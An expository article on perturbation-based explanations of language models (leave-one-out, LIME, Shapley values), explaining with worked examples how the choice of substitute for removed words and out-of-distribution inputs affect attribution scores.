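# Replacing or omitting words when explaining language models: the out-of-distribution problem in perturbation-based explanations

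## How removing words yields an explanation

Perturbation-based explanations are methods for explaining why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. A program alters part of the input, runs the model again and treats the change in output as a measure of how much that part mattered. For text models, this usually means removing words. Researchers applied the idea to sentiment classifiers in the mid-2010s and now apply it to chat models. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) points out that the approach is practical for chat models because it requires no access to the model's internals.

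Removing a word from a language model's input is difficult because the gap must be either closed or filled. Both create a new text that may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model learned from. The explanation's scores can also depend on how the word was removed.

### What an attribution is for

An attribution is the score that a method gives to one feature of the input. A feature can be a token (a word or piece of a word that a language model processes as one unit), a whole word, a sentence or a passage. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the user's question as which features mattered, and by how much. To answer it, the method divides the credit for one prediction among the features. A feature's score is positive if it raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

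Users usually want an explanation to help them decide whether to trust the model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. But the attributions for one post put much of the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which users could not have detected from its accuracy alone.

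That diagnosis holds only if the classifier depended on those words. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how sensible people find the highlighted words. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous because nothing about it looks wrong. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) write in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that people expect an attribution to reflect how the model has learned to treat features as evidence for or against a decision. An attribution does not show whether the decision was right.

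### Leave-one-out

The example below uses a sentiment classifier and the sentence "The plot is not bad". To keep the arithmetic short, only "not" and "bad" receive scores, and the other words always stay in the sentence. The classifier's outputs are invented.

| Words kept | Remaining text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| not, bad | The plot is not bad | 0.80 |
| bad | The plot is bad | 0.10 |
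| not | The plot is not | 0.40 |
| neither | The plot is | 0.50 |

Write $x$ for the text, $D = \{1, \dots, d\}$ for the set of its $d$ features, and $f(x)$ for the model's output. Let $S$ be any subset of $D$, and let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in $S$ remain, so that $v(D) = f(x)$. Leave-one-out scores feature $i$ by the change in output when it alone is removed:

$$a_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

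Here "not" scores 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 and "bad" scores 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40.

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied an early version of this method to three recurrent networks, a type of model that predates today's language models. They erased words from movie-review sentences and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words had negative scores, meaning that the correct label became more likely when they were erased. One was "revelatory", in a negative review that called a film flat but praised one performance. Li and his co-authors used such cases for error analysis. Here, the network had treated "revelatory" as a sign of a positive review and failed to account for the concession around it.

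Leave-one-out needs only one run of the model per feature, plus one for the original input. But it measures the effect of removing each word only while all the others are present. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", removing either one may change almost nothing, so both words score near zero even though together they determine the prediction. The scores also need not sum to any particular value. In the example they sum to 1.10, which is more than the probability they are meant to explain.

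### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which removes many words at once and looks for a pattern across the results.

1. Represent each altered text by a list $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, in which $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent.
2. Draw a few thousand such lists at random. The number of words to keep is itself random, so the average sample lacks roughly half the text.
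3. Run the model on every altered text.
4. Give each sample a weight $\pi(z)$ that shrinks with its distance from the original. Ribeiro and colleagues use $\exp(-\text{dist}^2/\sigma^2)$, where dist is the cosine distance between the two texts and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs and read off its coefficients as attributions.

Without the extra term that limits the number of words in the explanation, the fit is the least-squares problem

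$$\min_{w_0, \dots, w_d} \ \sum_{z} \pi(z) \Big( v(S_z) - w_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i z_i \Big)^2,$$

where $S_z$ is the set of words present in sample $z$, $w_0$ is a constant and $w_i$ is the attribution of word $i$.

If the four texts in the example receive equal weight, the fit gives "not" a score of 0.30 and "bad" a score of 0, with a constant of 0.30. It misses all four outputs by 0.20 because the effect of "not" depends on whether "bad" follows it, and a sum of separate contributions cannot represent that dependence.

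### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it jointly. For text, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. The calculation starts with no features, adds them one at a time in some order, and records how much the output changes with each addition. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders.

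The example has two orders. If "not" arrives first, it moves the output from 0.50 to 0.40, and "bad" then moves it to 0.80. If "bad" arrives first, the output drops to 0.10 and "not" lifts it to 0.80. So "not" contributes −0.10 in one order and +0.70 in the other, for an average of 0.30. The contributions of "bad", +0.40 and −0.40, cancel to 0. In general

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \Big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \Big),$$

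where $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of feature $i$, $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$, and the binomial coefficient counts the subsets of that size that leave out $i$. Every size of subset therefore carries the same total weight.

The formula is appealing because it is the only one that satisfies four conditions. The scores add up to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the output for the full text and for the empty one, here 0.30. Two features that contribute equally to every subset get the same score. A feature that never changes the output gets a score of zero. If two payoffs are added together, so are their Shapley values.

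An exact answer requires $v(S)$ for all $2^d$ subsets, which for a twenty-word sentence means more than a million runs of the model. Methods for language models therefore use a sample of the subsets. TokenSHAP, described in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, estimates the score of each prompt token from a random selection of subsets. Chat models usually draw their answers at random, so the same prompt can yield different outputs. *llmSHAP* (2025) handles this by averaging several outputs per subset, and warns that some of the guarantees above can fail when $v(S)$ changes from one draw to the next.

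### The output that the model does not define

These three methods are more closely related than they look. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that LIME's regression, without its limit on the number of words, can reproduce the other two. If it gives weight only to the full text and the texts with one feature missing, its coefficients are the leave-one-out scores. If it weights each subset by

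$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

they are the Shapley values. All three methods, in other words, draw on the same table of outputs $v(S)$ and differ in how they weight its entries. Switching from one method to another does nothing about a badly filled table.

The trained model $f$ gives a value only for $v(D)$, where no words are missing. A language model maps token sequences to outputs, and it has no input that means "a word stood here, but its identity is unknown". This is easy to overlook because a language model can process a shorter sentence, whereas a classifier that expects twelve measurements from a patient will fail if it gets eleven. When "not" is removed from "The plot is not bad", the model processes "The plot is bad" as a complete sentence with the opposite meaning. Using that output to represent the original sentence with one word withheld requires a further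 assumption.

A removal rule is the procedure that supplies the missing values. It turns the text and a subset $S$ into an ordinary token sequence, the reference input, which the model can process:

$$v(S) = f(\text{Replace}(x, S)).$$

The name Replace follows Hase and colleagues, who emphasise that a word is important only compared with such an altered text. Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that in Shapley-based methods the most consequential one is often how absence is defined.

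The choice of feature also matters. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for language models that classify table rows written out as text, gives the example of removing the token "5" from "Age: 50". This leaves "Age: 0", a false statement about the person. The method therefore removes the whole entry, "Age: 50".

### Two kinds of language model and the available removal rules

The natural ways to remove a word depend on how the model was trained. A masked language model, such as BERT, learns to predict hidden tokens from the context on both sides. A special mask token marks the hidden positions, so it is an obvious stand-in for a missing word. But before such a model can classify reviews, it usually goes through fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of one task, and those examples normally contain no mask tokens.

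An autoregressive language model, the kind behind chat systems, learns to predict the next token from the preceding ones. Its standard training doesn't hide words in the middle of a text, so the model has no built-in token to mark where words are missing.

The main removal rules are these:

- Deletion takes the feature out and closes the gap, so that the text becomes shorter.
- A placeholder token, such as the mask token, an unknown-word token or an ellipsis, takes the feature's position.
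- A zero vector replaces the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.
- Attention masking leaves the text alone and stops the model from drawing on the token at that position.
- A sampled substitute is a word drawn from a language model's predictions for the empty position, often with an average over many draws.
- A neutral substitute is a word that fits the sentence and is meant to carry little of the meaning under study.
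- An antonym substitute is a word of opposite meaning.

### Three separate choices

Covert and colleagues define a removal-based explanation by three choices: the removal rule, the model behaviour to explain, and the way to summarise each feature's influence. They describe 26 existing methods in these terms, most of them for images and tables, and stress that the choices are independent, so any removal rule can go with any summary. The methods above fit this framework as follows.

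| Method | How features are removed | Behaviour explained | How influence is summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, as Li and colleagues ran it | Erasing the word | Log-likelihood of the correct label | Change when one word goes |
| LIME for text | Commonly deletion | Probability of one class | Coefficients of a linear fit |
| SHAP, the best-known Shapley method | Averaging over other values of the missing features | The model's prediction | Shapley value |

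A score based on the correct label shows which words helped the model to be right, while a score based on the predicted label shows which words led it to its answer, right or wrong. For a chat model, the output is a whole response, which a method must first reduce to a number. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses the log of the ratio of the response's probability given the full prompt to its probability when one prompt token could have been anything in the vocabulary. This is leave-one-out on a logarithmic scale, with an unusual removal rule that keeps the prompt at its original length.

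### Measuring faithfulness

There is no answer key for attributions, since nobody knows in advance which words a model depends on. The most common tests therefore remove words again. Let $R$ be the set of top-scored features. In the notation used here, the two measures that DeYoung and colleagues adopted are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = v(D) - v(D \setminus R),$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = v(D) - v(R).$$

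Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the top-scored words are removed. A high value is good because it means the removed words mattered to the prediction. Sufficiency is the fall in confidence when only those words are kept, so a low value is good. Either measure is negative if altering the text raises the model's confidence. DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens so that it doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

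Their results on movie reviews, from a BERT-based classifier of that period, show that faithfulness and plausibility can differ. They compared LIME with attention weights, the numbers inside a network that govern how strongly it draws on each token. Attention agreed better with the passages that human annotators had marked (0.417 against 0.280, on a measure where random scores reached 0.259), so a reader judging by eye would have preferred it. But LIME had the higher comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129, with 0.058 for random scores. Sufficiency was nearly equal, at 0.093 for LIME and 0.097 for attention.

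These figures also depend on a removal rule, in this case deletion. The average review in the set has 774 tokens, so at the 1% level sufficiency is the model's confidence in a text of about eight disconnected words. Comprehensiveness stays closer to the original text, but it overlaps with the methods under test because, when $R$ contains a single word, its formula is identical to that word's leave-one-out score.

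## How the substitute for a missing word changes the scores

Changing the removal rule can change every score, even if the model and the original text stay the same. An example with two scored words is small enough to work through by hand.

### One sentence under three removal rules

A classifier gives the sentence "The film is not bad" a 0.70 probability of being "positive". The features scored are "not" and "bad". The three rules for removing a word are to delete it, replace it with a neutral substitute, or replace it with an antonym. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) offers the same three rules as variants of one Shapley-style method for chat models.

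Under the neutral rule, "really" replaces "not" and "long" replaces "bad". Under the antonym rule, "good" replaces "bad". "Not" has no antonym, so "really" replaces it again. All the numbers are invented.

| Words kept | Deletion | Neutral substitutes | Antonym substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | "not bad": 0.70 | "not bad": 0.70 | "not bad": 0.70 |
| not | "not": 0.30 | "not long": 0.55 | "not good": 0.08 |
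| bad | "bad": 0.05 | "really bad": 0.03 | "really bad": 0.03 |
| neither | "The film is": 0.50 | "really long": 0.40 | "really good": 0.97 |

Each Shapley value here averages two changes in output, first with the other word present and then with it missing. For "not":

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{deletion:}\quad & \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.70-0.05)+(0.30-0.50)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.65-0.20) = +0.225\\
\text{neutral:}\quad & \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.70-0.03)+(0.55-0.40)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.67+0.15) = +0.41\\
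\text{antonym:}\quad & \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.70-0.03)+(0.08-0.97)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.67-0.89) = -0.11
\end{aligned}
$$

For "bad":

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{deletion:}\quad & \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.70-0.30)+(0.05-0.50)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.40-0.45) = -0.025\\
\text{neutral:}\quad & \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.70-0.55)+(0.03-0.40)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.15-0.37) = -0.11\\
\text{antonym:}\quad & \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.70-0.08)+(0.03-0.97)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.62-0.94) = -0.16
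\end{aligned}
$$

The score for "not" averages its effect when "bad" is present and its effect when "bad" is omitted or replaced. When "bad" is present, "not" raises the output by about the same amount under every rule (0.65, 0.67 and 0.67). Otherwise, "not" lowers the output by 0.20 when nothing follows it, raises it by 0.15 before "long" and lowers it by 0.89 before "good". The score becomes negative under the antonym rule, which replaces "bad" with "good", because "not bad" is only mild praise while "not good" is clear criticism.

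The score of −0.11 is what remains after two large effects nearly cancel, and only one of them concerns the sentence that the reviewer wrote. A reader could therefore wrongly conclude that "not" made this review look worse and that it mattered little.

Leave-one-out avoids this problem because its score depends only on the substitute for the scored word, whereas a Shapley value also depends on the substitutes for all the other words. It uses only the first bracket of each line, so it gives "not" scores of 0.65, 0.67 and 0.67, and "bad" scores of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.62. However, it gives "bad" a positive score under all three rules and doesn't measure how negative the word is without "not" in front of it.

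### What the scores add up to

Shapley values sum to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$, and the removal rule sets $v(\varnothing)$, the output when every scored feature is missing. The three pairs of scores above add up as follows:

- Deletion: 0.225 − 0.025 = 0.20, which is 0.70 − 0.50.
- Neutral substitutes: 0.41 − 0.11 = 0.30, which is 0.70 − 0.40.
- Antonym substitutes: −0.11 − 0.16 = −0.27, which is 0.70 − 0.97.

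A new reference input therefore changes the total that the method divides among the words. Switching from deletion to antonyms lowers this total by 0.47, the difference between the two reference outputs, and "not" accounts for 0.335 of the drop. When the reference scores higher than the original, as "really good" does here, at least one word must receive a negative score.

In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) used BART-Large-MNLI to assign companies to industry sectors. They publish its outputs for a real sentence, "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace", and for the versions left after deleting "AI", "lending" or both. The probability of "technology" was 0.56 for the full sentence, 0.82 without "lending", 0.05 without "AI" and 0.24 without either. So "AI" scores ½(0.51 + 0.58), or about 0.55, and "lending" scores ½(−0.26 − 0.19), or about −0.22. Together, the scores account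 for the 0.32 difference in probability between the full sentence and "The company is a leading marketplace". They don't explain why the shorter sentence already had a probability of 0.24.

Choosing a reference with an output near zero limits this unexplained remainder, because the scores then account for nearly the whole prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) recommends this for integrated gradients, which also needs a reference input. The method moves in small steps from the reference to the original along a straight line through the model's embeddings, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. Its scores also sum to the difference between the outputs for the original and the reference.

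Whether a reference text that scores near zero is neutral depends on the output scale. Chen and Guo use a sentiment score from −1 to 1, and their reference "The company reported financial statement for this year" scores −0.04, which is close to neutral. If the output is instead the probability of "positive", a score near zero means the model classifies the text as clearly negative.

Fixed placeholders don't guarantee a near-zero output either. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports a language model's output for inputs containing only mask tokens or only padding tokens, which normally fill short texts up to a fixed length. The outputs were 0.05 for masks and 0.80 for padding at 25 tokens, and 1.36 and 1.40 at a single token. Two explanations of the same 25-token text, one using each placeholder, would have totals 0.75 apart. Even with one placeholder throughout, the reference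 output would differ between short and long texts.

### The linear case

In a linear model the effect of the reference follows a simple formula. Suppose that

$$f(x) = w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $w_j$ its weight. Replacing $x_i$ by a reference value $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, whatever values the other features have. Every term in the Shapley average is therefore the same, and so is the leave-one-out score:

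$$\phi_i = a_i = w_i\,(x_i - r_i).$$

Integrated gradients also gives this result, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found this agreement when it compared methods on a linear classifier that took the internal features of GPT-2 Small as input. The comparison was useful only as a sanity check, so the study repeated it with a nonlinear classifier.

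Suppose a text model adds up word strengths: "bad" counts −2, "long" −0.5 and "good" +2, and a deleted word counts 0. The score of "bad" is then −2 if the word is deleted, −1.5 if "long" replaces it and −4 if "good" does. Anyone who knows the strengths can convert one of these scores into another by adding a constant, and the choice between "long" and "good" doesn't affect the scores of other words.

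A feature can go from important to irrelevant when the reference value changes. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) trained a network on simulated data in which one feature had a weight of 1 and a mean of 2. That feature contributes 2 on average when the reference is zero, and 0 on average when the reference is its own mean. An individual case with exactly the mean value would get the same two scores.

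The formula also gives a score of zero whenever a feature already equals its reference value. If a review calls a film "long" and the removal rule also puts "long" in that position, the input doesn't change and the word scores zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) attributes this ambiguity to the requirement that the reference itself be a possible input. The model receives the same input whether "long" is the reviewer's word or marks a missing one.

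### Saturation and interaction

Language models aren't linear, and two departures from linearity matter most here.

Saturation means that the output stops changing once the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the invented model can't output more than 3, and a review contains "wonderful" and "superb", each with a strength of 3. The sum is 6, but the output is 3. Under deletion, either word alone gives 3 and neither gives 0, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5. If "decent", with a strength of 1.5, replaces each missing word instead, the sum is 4.5 with one replacement and 3 with two. Both sums are enough to reach the maximum output, so the output never changes and both scores are zero. The linear formula would have given each word 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

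Interaction means that the effect of one word depends on another. Add a product term to a model with two features:

$$f(x) = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + c\,x_1x_2.$$

The Shapley value of the first feature is then

$$\phi_1 = (x_1 - r_1)\left(w_1 + c\,\frac{x_2 + r_2}{2}\right).$$

The weight of the first feature now depends on $r_2$, the reference value of the second. Let $x_1$ be 1 for "not" and 0 for "really", let $x_2$ be the strength of the adjective, and set $w_1 = 0$ and $c = -1$, so that "not" reverses whatever follows it. In "not bad", the score of "not" is 1.25 if "long" replaces "bad", 0 if "good" does, and −0.5 if a word with a strength of 3 does. A constant correction can't remove this dependence, because the size of the shift depends on how the two words interact.

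Chen and Guo prove that a word's Shapley value can't be negative if the model's output is at least as high with the word as with its substitute in every context. This holds whatever replaces the other words. "Strong" in "strong earnings" plausibly meets this condition, but "not" and other words that mainly change the meaning of their neighbours fail it.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) extends the analysis to smooth models in general, in which an attribution is a polynomial in the distance between a feature and its reference value. If every feature has the same constant reference, such as the all-zero vector, values far from it may get too much credit, and values close to it may get too little even if they are important to the decision.

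### What researchers have measured on text

*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) found that the choice of reference can significantly alter attributions on tabular data. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) found statistically significant differences between the Shapley values that different removal rules produced.

The most informative measurements for text come from the BERT generation of models. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial tokens that determined the label in the training data. They confirmed that the trained models relied on these tokens. Accuracy was close to 100% on test texts that contained them, while models without this training scored 50%. A faithful explanation should therefore rank the planted tokens first. The table shows what share of the top-ranked tokens were planted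 when the researchers applied integrated gradients to BERT with each of three references. In the "ordered pair" condition, the order of two planted tokens determined the label.

| Texts and planted tokens | Zero vector | Mask token | Padding token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentiment texts, single token | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Short sentiment texts, ordered pair | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Long film reviews, single token | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
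| Long film reviews, ordered pair | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia comments, single token | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Wikipedia comments, ordered pair | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.18 |

The padding token did best in the first row and worst in all the others, so someone testing only one dataset and one kind of shortcut could have chosen it. The mask token was the best of the three overall. But when Bastings and colleagues applied LIME to BERT, an unknown-word token usually beat the mask token. The largest gap was 0.88 against 0.62, on short texts where a planted token mattered only when another was also present. Deleting the words was worse on average than either placeholder. So the best reference differed between methods, even on the same models.

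The more recent *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) found much less sensitivity to the choice of reference. It compared four references (the zero vector, the mask token, the padding token and the average embedding) on four collections of texts, using a RoBERTa model that rates how goal-directed a text sounds. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency curves for the four references almost coincided. The mask token was consistently the worst, by a small but statistically significant margin, and the researchers chose the zero vector.

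The scores themselves could still differ widely, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as Aghababaei and colleagues computed them, depend only on the order of the words by absolute score. In the "not bad" example, deletion and neutral substitutes both rank "not" first, so they would get identical results on these metrics, although one gives the word 0.225 and the other 0.41. A flipped sign wouldn't change the results either. The study shows that the four references led to rankings of similar quality for this model, but not that a user would see the same explanation with each one.

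Aghababaei and colleagues also noticed that negations often received most of the score, as "not" did in a sentence that described people as "not lazy". They therefore added up the scores of grammatically linked words and displayed the total. For "not bad", this avoids having to divide credit between the two words, but the total is still 0.20, 0.30 or −0.27, depending on the reference.

Privacy research provides indirect evidence for recent language models. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) compared removing a personal detail from a prompt with replacing it by a made-up one, and measured how useful the answers remained. When the prompt asked for a task involving health information, removal scored 14.04 points higher, because the model based its answer on the made-up condition. When users wanted a personal, empathetic reply, replacement scored 1.64 points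 higher. The study didn't compute attributions, but these differences would affect the scores of any attribution method that uses the model's outputs for such prompts.

### A changed question or a wrong answer

Different substitutes can produce different scores that are all correct, because the scores measure different things. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a software library in which users choose the reference value for each part of a prompt. One example prompt begins "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer" and asks the model to continue with his interests. If "Seattle" replaces "Palm Coast", the score measures the effect of Palm Coast compared with Seattle. A user can also replace "Dave" with names drawn at random from a list of common ones, which measures the effect of "Dave" compared with a typical name. Deleting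 the city would measure the effect of mentioning a city at all.

The same holds for "not bad". The antonym scores explain why the model rates the sentence below "The film is really good", and the neutral scores explain why the model rates it above "The film is really long". Sarpong and Commey argue that, for attribution methods in general, asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed until someone states the assumptions behind each. An explanation that reports "not: −0.11" without its reference input is incomplete.

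An error, by contrast, is a failure to answer the question that the user chose. The simplest kind comes from running the model too few times. When Bastings and colleagues ran LIME on the Wikipedia comments with a single planted token, its precision was 0.67 with 100 altered texts, 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000. More computation fixes this kind of error, but it can't turn a score for deleting a word into a score for replacing it with its antonym. For integrated gradients, the choice of reference mattered far more than the number of steps, since raising that number from 100 to 1,000 barely changed most results.

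The sum property provides a partial check. If the scores don't add up to the difference between the two outputs, the calculation is inaccurate. Aghababaei and colleagues used this test to choose 300 steps. But the antonym scores in the example add up exactly, so the test can't detect a misreading of them.

A substitute can also be less neutral than intended. "The film is really long" gets only 0.40, perhaps because reviewers tend to mention length as a complaint. If the user wanted to compare the original with a text that expresses no opinion, and such a text would get 0.50, the sum of the scores for "not" and "bad" is 0.10 too high. In that case, the model's outputs are accurate, but the reference input isn't the neutral text the user wanted.

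The hardest case is an output that may not represent anything. Deleting the last word requires a value for "The film is not", and the classifier outputs 0.30. This could be a reasonable estimate for a sentence whose last word is unknown, or an accident of how the model handles a broken sentence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as its reference because its model learned during training to treat that token as missing information. According to the paper, autoregressive models never learned to interpret zero vectors or padding as an absence. For such models, the question can be clear and the arithmetic exact even though one of the outputs used in the calculation has no reliable meaning.

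## What out-of-distribution means here and why it matters

Researchers call broken texts such as "The film is not" out-of-distribution, but they use the term for several problems, and a text can have one without the others. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that people may believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data when the progress holds only in limited cases.

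### Three meanings of the term

In work on explanations, "out-of-distribution" can mean text that is improbable as language, input unlike the fine-tuning data, or input on which the model's output is unreliable. "The film is not" is improbable as a complete sentence. But improbable text can still resemble the fine-tuning data. If developers fine-tune a classifier on reviews with half the words deleted, that data will include many inputs like "film not bad", which hardly anyone would write.

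Fluent text can still be unfamiliar to a model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether one sentence implies another. They tested it on HANS, a collection designed to catch models that predict implication because the sentences share words. In one type of pair, the doctor visits the lawyer in one sentence and the lawyer visits the doctor in the other. Both sentences are ordinary English, but the pair is unlike most pairs in MNLI.

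Unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to bad output. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) gives the example of film reviews from IMDB and book reviews from GoodReads. Words of praise such as "beautifully" are much the same on both sites, while the background vocabulary changes, so a film-review classifier could do well on book reviews. Models also make mistakes on familiar input. McCoy and his co-authors fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, and all 100 mislabelled the same 526 of 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs. One pair was "Clearly, yes" followed by "Obviously, the answer is yes", where the correct label is that the first implies the second.

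Reliability is the hardest of these properties to define for an altered text. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, so two models trained on the same data can have different scopes. This definition can't be applied to "The film is not", which has no correct answer. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications. It includes the condition that the predictions of a set of models should lie close together, which can be checked without a correct answer. This suggests training several copies of the classifier and comparing their predictions on the altered text.

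A single model's confidence cannot replace that check. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier trained only on cats and dogs can be confidently wrong about other inputs. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most of the literature on detecting out-of-distribution inputs concerns classes that the model never learned, but removing three words from a film review does not put it in a new class.

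Hase and colleagues call an input out-of-distribution if it doesn't come from the data distribution used in training or, for a fine-tuned model, in fine-tuning. Applying this definition doesn't require running the model. But they measure how far out-of-distribution an altered text is using the model's accuracy, which measures reliability. Still, they remove the same words under every removal rule, so differences in accuracy between rules can't come from the choice of words.

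### Lost information or an unfamiliar input

The best-known argument against testing models on altered inputs comes from image classification. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) examines a common test of explanations, which removes the pixels with the highest importance scores and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. The test alone can't show whether accuracy fell because those pixels contained information the model needed or because the model had never seen images with so many pixels missing.

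They showed how large the second effect can be with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. It labelled 76.68% of unaltered test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But when they trained new copies of the network on images altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contained enough information to classify most images, so missing information can't explain most of the fall to 0.5%.

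The same ambiguity affects text. If a classifier's confidence drops by 0.60 after we replace ten words with mask tokens, the cause could be the missing words or the row of masks. Sarpong and Commey repeated this warning in 2026.

Hase and colleagues reply that, for a single trained model, replacing the features unambiguously changed the prediction. They argue that a model for which the altered input was in-distribution would have been trained on different data, so it would be a different model, and how it would have behaved is a separate question. Hooker and her co-authors concede part of this, since they list as a limitation that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the explanation.

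A simulation by Hooker and colleagues illustrates the reply. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried a signal about the label, and fitted a linear model by least squares. Removing the other 12 features quickly reduced its accuracy, but a model refitted without them did as well as before. Hooker and colleagues consider the drop misleading because it makes a ranking with the 12 uninformative features at the top look good. However, all 16 features shared a source of random noise, and a least-squares model generally gives the 12 nonzero weights in such data because it can use them to cancel the noise in the other four. The fitted model therefore depends on the 12 features, even though they contain no information about the label by themselves, and a faithful attribution would give them credit.

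The reply settles what caused the change, but a replacement both removes a word and adds something in its place. Suppose that covering "not" with a mask token lowers the output by 0.65. A reader will take 0.65 as the effect of losing "not", although the mask token itself may have lowered the output. A rough check is to cover a word that expresses no opinion, such as "film", and see whether the output falls there too. Hooker and colleagues' concern therefore still applies to how the change is interpreted. Hase and his co-authors agree that altered inputs are a problem, but they think the claim needs a stronger argument.

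### The social misalignment argument

An explanation is socially misaligned, in a term that Hase and colleagues take from Jacovi and Goldberg, when people expect it to convey one kind of information and it conveys another. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its training data.
2. Removing features generally produces inputs that are out-of-distribution for the model.
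3. The model has no data from which to learn how to treat such inputs, so its output there depends heavily on the model prior and the random seed. The model prior is the set of tendencies that the design builds in before training. The seed fixes the random choices made during training, such as some of the initial weights and the order of the examples.
4. Attributions computed from these outputs therefore depend on factors that people don't expect to matter.

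Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a BERT model trained on a sentiment dictionary to classify single words by sentiment. To remove a word, they replace it with the mask token, so every altered input is a lone mask token and every score depends on the model's output for that input. The model can't have learned this output from the data, because the dictionary has no entry for the mask token.

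With invented numbers, suppose two copies of this classifier differ only in their seed and agree on every word in the dictionary.

| Input or score | Seed A | Seed B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" for "wonderful" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of "positive" for "watchable" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "positive" for the mask token | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Score of "wonderful" | +0.65 | +0.05 |
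| Score of "watchable" | +0.30 | −0.30 |

"Watchable" counts as evidence for a positive label under one seed and against it under the other, although both copies learned the same thing about the word. The two words keep the same ranking because the same quantity is subtracted from both. In a longer text, the altered inputs differ from one another, so the ranking could also change.

The argument also applies to the faithfulness tests comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because they too use outputs for altered texts. Attributions are misaligned to the extent that the seed and the prior influence them, so the strength of the conclusion depends on the size of that influence.

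### What people expect from a score

Hase and colleagues suggest the expectation in the first premise but do not measure it. They use "people" to mean the typical person who has been told that attributions show which features are important to a decision, and they acknowledge that different groups may interpret the scores differently.

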